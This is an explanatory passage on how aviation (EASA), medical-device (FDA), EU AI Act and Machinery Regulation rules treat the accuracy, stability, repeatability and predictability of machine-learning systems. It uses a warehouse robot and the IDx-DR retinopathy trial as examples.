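Aviation regulators set numerical limits for the whole aircraft. For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable, which in practice means about once per billion flight hours or less. Regulators don't set a separate failure rate for software. Its developers instead follow a process that gets stricter as the consequences of an error become more serious, much as they do under IEC 61508.

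The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted this approach to machine learning in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems work with them as a team. The guidance applies to models that developers train beforehand and freeze before approval. Its objectives include several of the properties that make outputs predictable:

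- Generalisation. The applicant gives a quantified guarantee of how far performance in operation can differ from performance during development.
- Stability of the learning algorithm. Small changes to the training data don't change the resulting model too much.
- Stability of the trained model. Small changes to an input don't change the output too much, anywhere in the operational domain.
- Robustness. The model still behaves acceptably in adverse conditions.
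- Reproducible training. The applicant can show that the training process gives consistent results when someone repeats it.

The objective on generalisation is the most mathematical. If the model is fixed before the test and the *n* test cases are independent and representative, a result known as Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured error rate is misleading:

P(|measured error rate − true error rate| > ε) ≤ 2*e*^(−2*n*ε²)

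The developer needs 18,445 test cases to be 95 per cent confident that the measured error rate is within one percentage point of the true rate. That is far more than the 299 failure-free tests that support an upper limit of 1 per cent on the error rate, because the inequality holds whatever the true error rate is. Being within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 1.8 million test cases. A guarantee based on the training data is harder still to obtain because it needs an extra term for the model's flexibility. For deep networks, this term can be so large that the guarantee permits an error rate of 100 per cent.

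A developer therefore can't expect a generalisation guarantee alone to show that a network's failure rate is anywhere near one in a billion hours. The rest of the safety argument has to come from the architecture, for example from a supervisor.

The two kinds of stability also need different tests. The robot's engineer trained five networks from different random starting points, which gives some evidence that training is reproducible. To test the stability of the learning algorithm, she would have to vary the training data as well, for instance by leaving out a different tenth of the images each time.

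In November 2025, EASA proposed turning its guidance into detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, with acceptable means of compliance (Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07). An acceptable means of compliance is one way to satisfy a rule, and an applicant may propose another if it can convince the agency. In a second step, EASA would apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

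Industry has been writing a companion process standard for developing and approving aeronautical products that use AI, beginning with models trained offline. The American engineering society SAE calls it ARP6983, and the European organisation EUROCAE calls it ED-324. It describes the work that should produce the evidence an applicant needs to meet EASA's objectives. The applicant still derives the model's performance targets from the aircraft's safety assessment, and the regulator decides whether to accept them.

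### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI-enabled devices through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This resembles the GAMAB criterion, since the older device in effect sets the minimum standard. If no comparable device exists, the manufacturer of a low- or moderate-risk device can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA writes special requirements for the new type of device.

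The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, treats repeatability and reproducibility as part of performance validation, along with accuracy in the intended population and in relevant subgroups. For a device that reads photographs of the eye, testing repeatability would require several new photographs of each patient from one operator and camera, because rerunning a stored photograph would show very little. Testing reproducibility would also require new photographs from other operators and cameras.

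IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, was the first autonomous AI diagnostic device to get FDA authorisation, in April 2018. It tells staff in an ordinary clinic whether to refer a patient to an eye specialist, without a specialist checking the images. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, report on a trial with 900 participants at ten sites:

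| Measure | Mark set beforehand | Result | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (patients with the disease whom the device identified) | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity (patients without it whom the device cleared) | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

Both results are above their marks, but the interval for sensitivity extends below 85 per cent. The robot's engineer refused to claim a pass on repeatability while the confidence limit did not meet her mark. By her rule, the trial supports the claim about specificity but not a claim that true sensitivity is above 85 per cent. Whether a pass mark applies to the estimate or to the confidence limit can therefore matter as much as the mark itself.

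The FDA's rules for this type of device require a confidence interval for every performance metric and clinical data on how performance varies with the user and the camera. Analysts can't treat several samples from one patient as independent without a good reason. The robot's engineer needs to take the same precaution with consecutive camera frames.

The FDA also lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan to cover retraining. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test them, and what results they must achieve, so the acceptance criteria are fixed before anyone has seen the new model's results. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release changes that satisfy it without applying again each time.

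### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This means a consistent level of performance, not identical outputs. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time in January and 85 per cent in July would have trouble meeting this requirement even if it were deterministic. The procedure that averages random laser points could satisfy it although its answers vary.

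The Act doesn't define "appropriate", but other articles make the requirement more testable. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, whereas TR 5469 lets a team choose its thresholds after seeing the results. Under the Act, the provider still chooses the thresholds, which have to suit the system's intended purpose.

Article 13 is closer to the ISO/IEC definition of predictability. It requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy users can expect and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. For the robot, the instructions might include an expected rate of bad frames and a warning about low sun. An assessor could test these statements, like those in the robot's manual, on new scenes. But the Act doesn't require anyone to check what users understand from them, and a worker may never see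 the instructions.

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. If a provider follows one that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC assigned accuracy and robustness to part 2 of a planned standard on AI trustworthiness, prEN 18229. A standard for all high-risk systems can explain how to choose a metric and report its uncertainty, but it can hardly set one error rate for both exam marking and protective stops.

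The standards took longer than planned, which was one reason for delaying the law. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates for the high-risk requirements as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, although *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* describes automated driving as a high-risk application under the Act. The Act leaves cars mainly to vehicle legislation, and lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they add new rules on AI to that legislation. The Act treats aircraft the same way, which is part of the background to EASA's 2025 proposal.

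### The Machinery Regulation and self-evolving behaviour

The warehouse robot is a machine, so its makers also need to consider the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Under the Regulation, a manufacturer can't approve a safety component alone if it has fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour", uses machine learning and ensures a safety function. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, must assess it.

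The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase clearly covers a network that keeps learning in the warehouse, but it may not cover the robot's depth network, which learned from data and stopped learning before delivery. The word "evolving" suggests that only networks that keep learning count, though the reference to machine learning approaches could support a broader reading. A cautious manufacturer would ask a notified body early, because the answer determines whether outside assessors have to examine the network before sale.

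The technical requirements limit what the machine does rather than setting an error rate for its outputs. A control system with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

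Software that ensures a safety function must also allow data on its safety-related decisions to be recorded and kept for a year. An investigator can use this record to find out why a robot failed to stop, for example, but it doesn't make the software's next decision easier to predict.

Another requirement, on ergonomics, comes closest to covering people's ability to predict what a machine will do. Where relevant, an autonomous machine with self-evolving behaviour must communicate its planned actions, and the reasons for them, to operators in a way they can understand. The warehouse robot could use a light to signal that it is about to turn. An engineer could test the light by stopping a recording just before each turn and asking workers what the robot will do next. The Regulation sets no minimum share of correct answers.

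### Passing under one regime and failing under another

| Regime | What the developer shows about outputs | Who sets the pass mark | How it treats predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles: ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors are rare enough for the vehicle's safety requirements | The manufacturer, from a risk criterion for the vehicle | Draws on the properties in ISO/IEC 22989 |
| Aviation: EASA guidance | Generalisation, stability, robustness and reproducible training | The regulator for the aircraft; the applicant proposes targets for the model | Mostly through stability and generalisation |
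| Medical devices: FDA | Clinical performance, repeatability and reproducibility | The manufacturer proposes it and the FDA decides, often by comparison with an existing device | Mostly through precision and accuracy |
| AI Act: Articles 9, 13 and 15 | Appropriate accuracy that stays consistent, with expected levels stated to users | The provider, before testing | Through consistent performance and the instructions for use |
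| Machinery Regulation | The machine stays within its task and movement space, and people can correct it | Legal limits on behaviour; the manufacturer sets the details | Through limits on behaviour and communication of planned actions |

Regulators and standards differ most obviously in how much error they allow. IDx-DR missed about one in eight patients with the disease, which was acceptable because many of them might otherwise have had no eye examination. A low-demand safety function that failed to act one time in eight wouldn't reach even SIL 1, which has a limit of one failure in ten demands. The AI Act could accommodate both error rates, since what it considers "appropriate" depends on the system's purpose.

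A developer can also fail because its training process gives inconsistent results. If only three of five trained networks meet the pass marks for distance errors, a manufacturer might select one of the three and test it thoroughly. Strong clinical results for that network could be enough in a medical submission, but under EASA's guidance the two failed networks would count against the claim that the training process is reproducible, however well the selected network performs.

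A medical manufacturer with an authorised change control plan can retrain its model and release the new version if it passes the agreed tests. But EASA's guidance assumes a frozen model, so an aircraft developer can't rely on approval of one version extending to the next.

Finally, a device can perform consistently without being repeatable. Suppose a device adds randomness to its calculations and is right 90 per cent of the time for every patient, with errors that are independent between readings of the same eye. Its accuracy never changes, so it could meet the consistency requirement in Article 15. But two readings of the same eye will disagree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of cases. A repeatability study for the FDA would reveal this disagreement, and the manufacturer would have to explain why a patient's referral should depend on which reading the clinic took.
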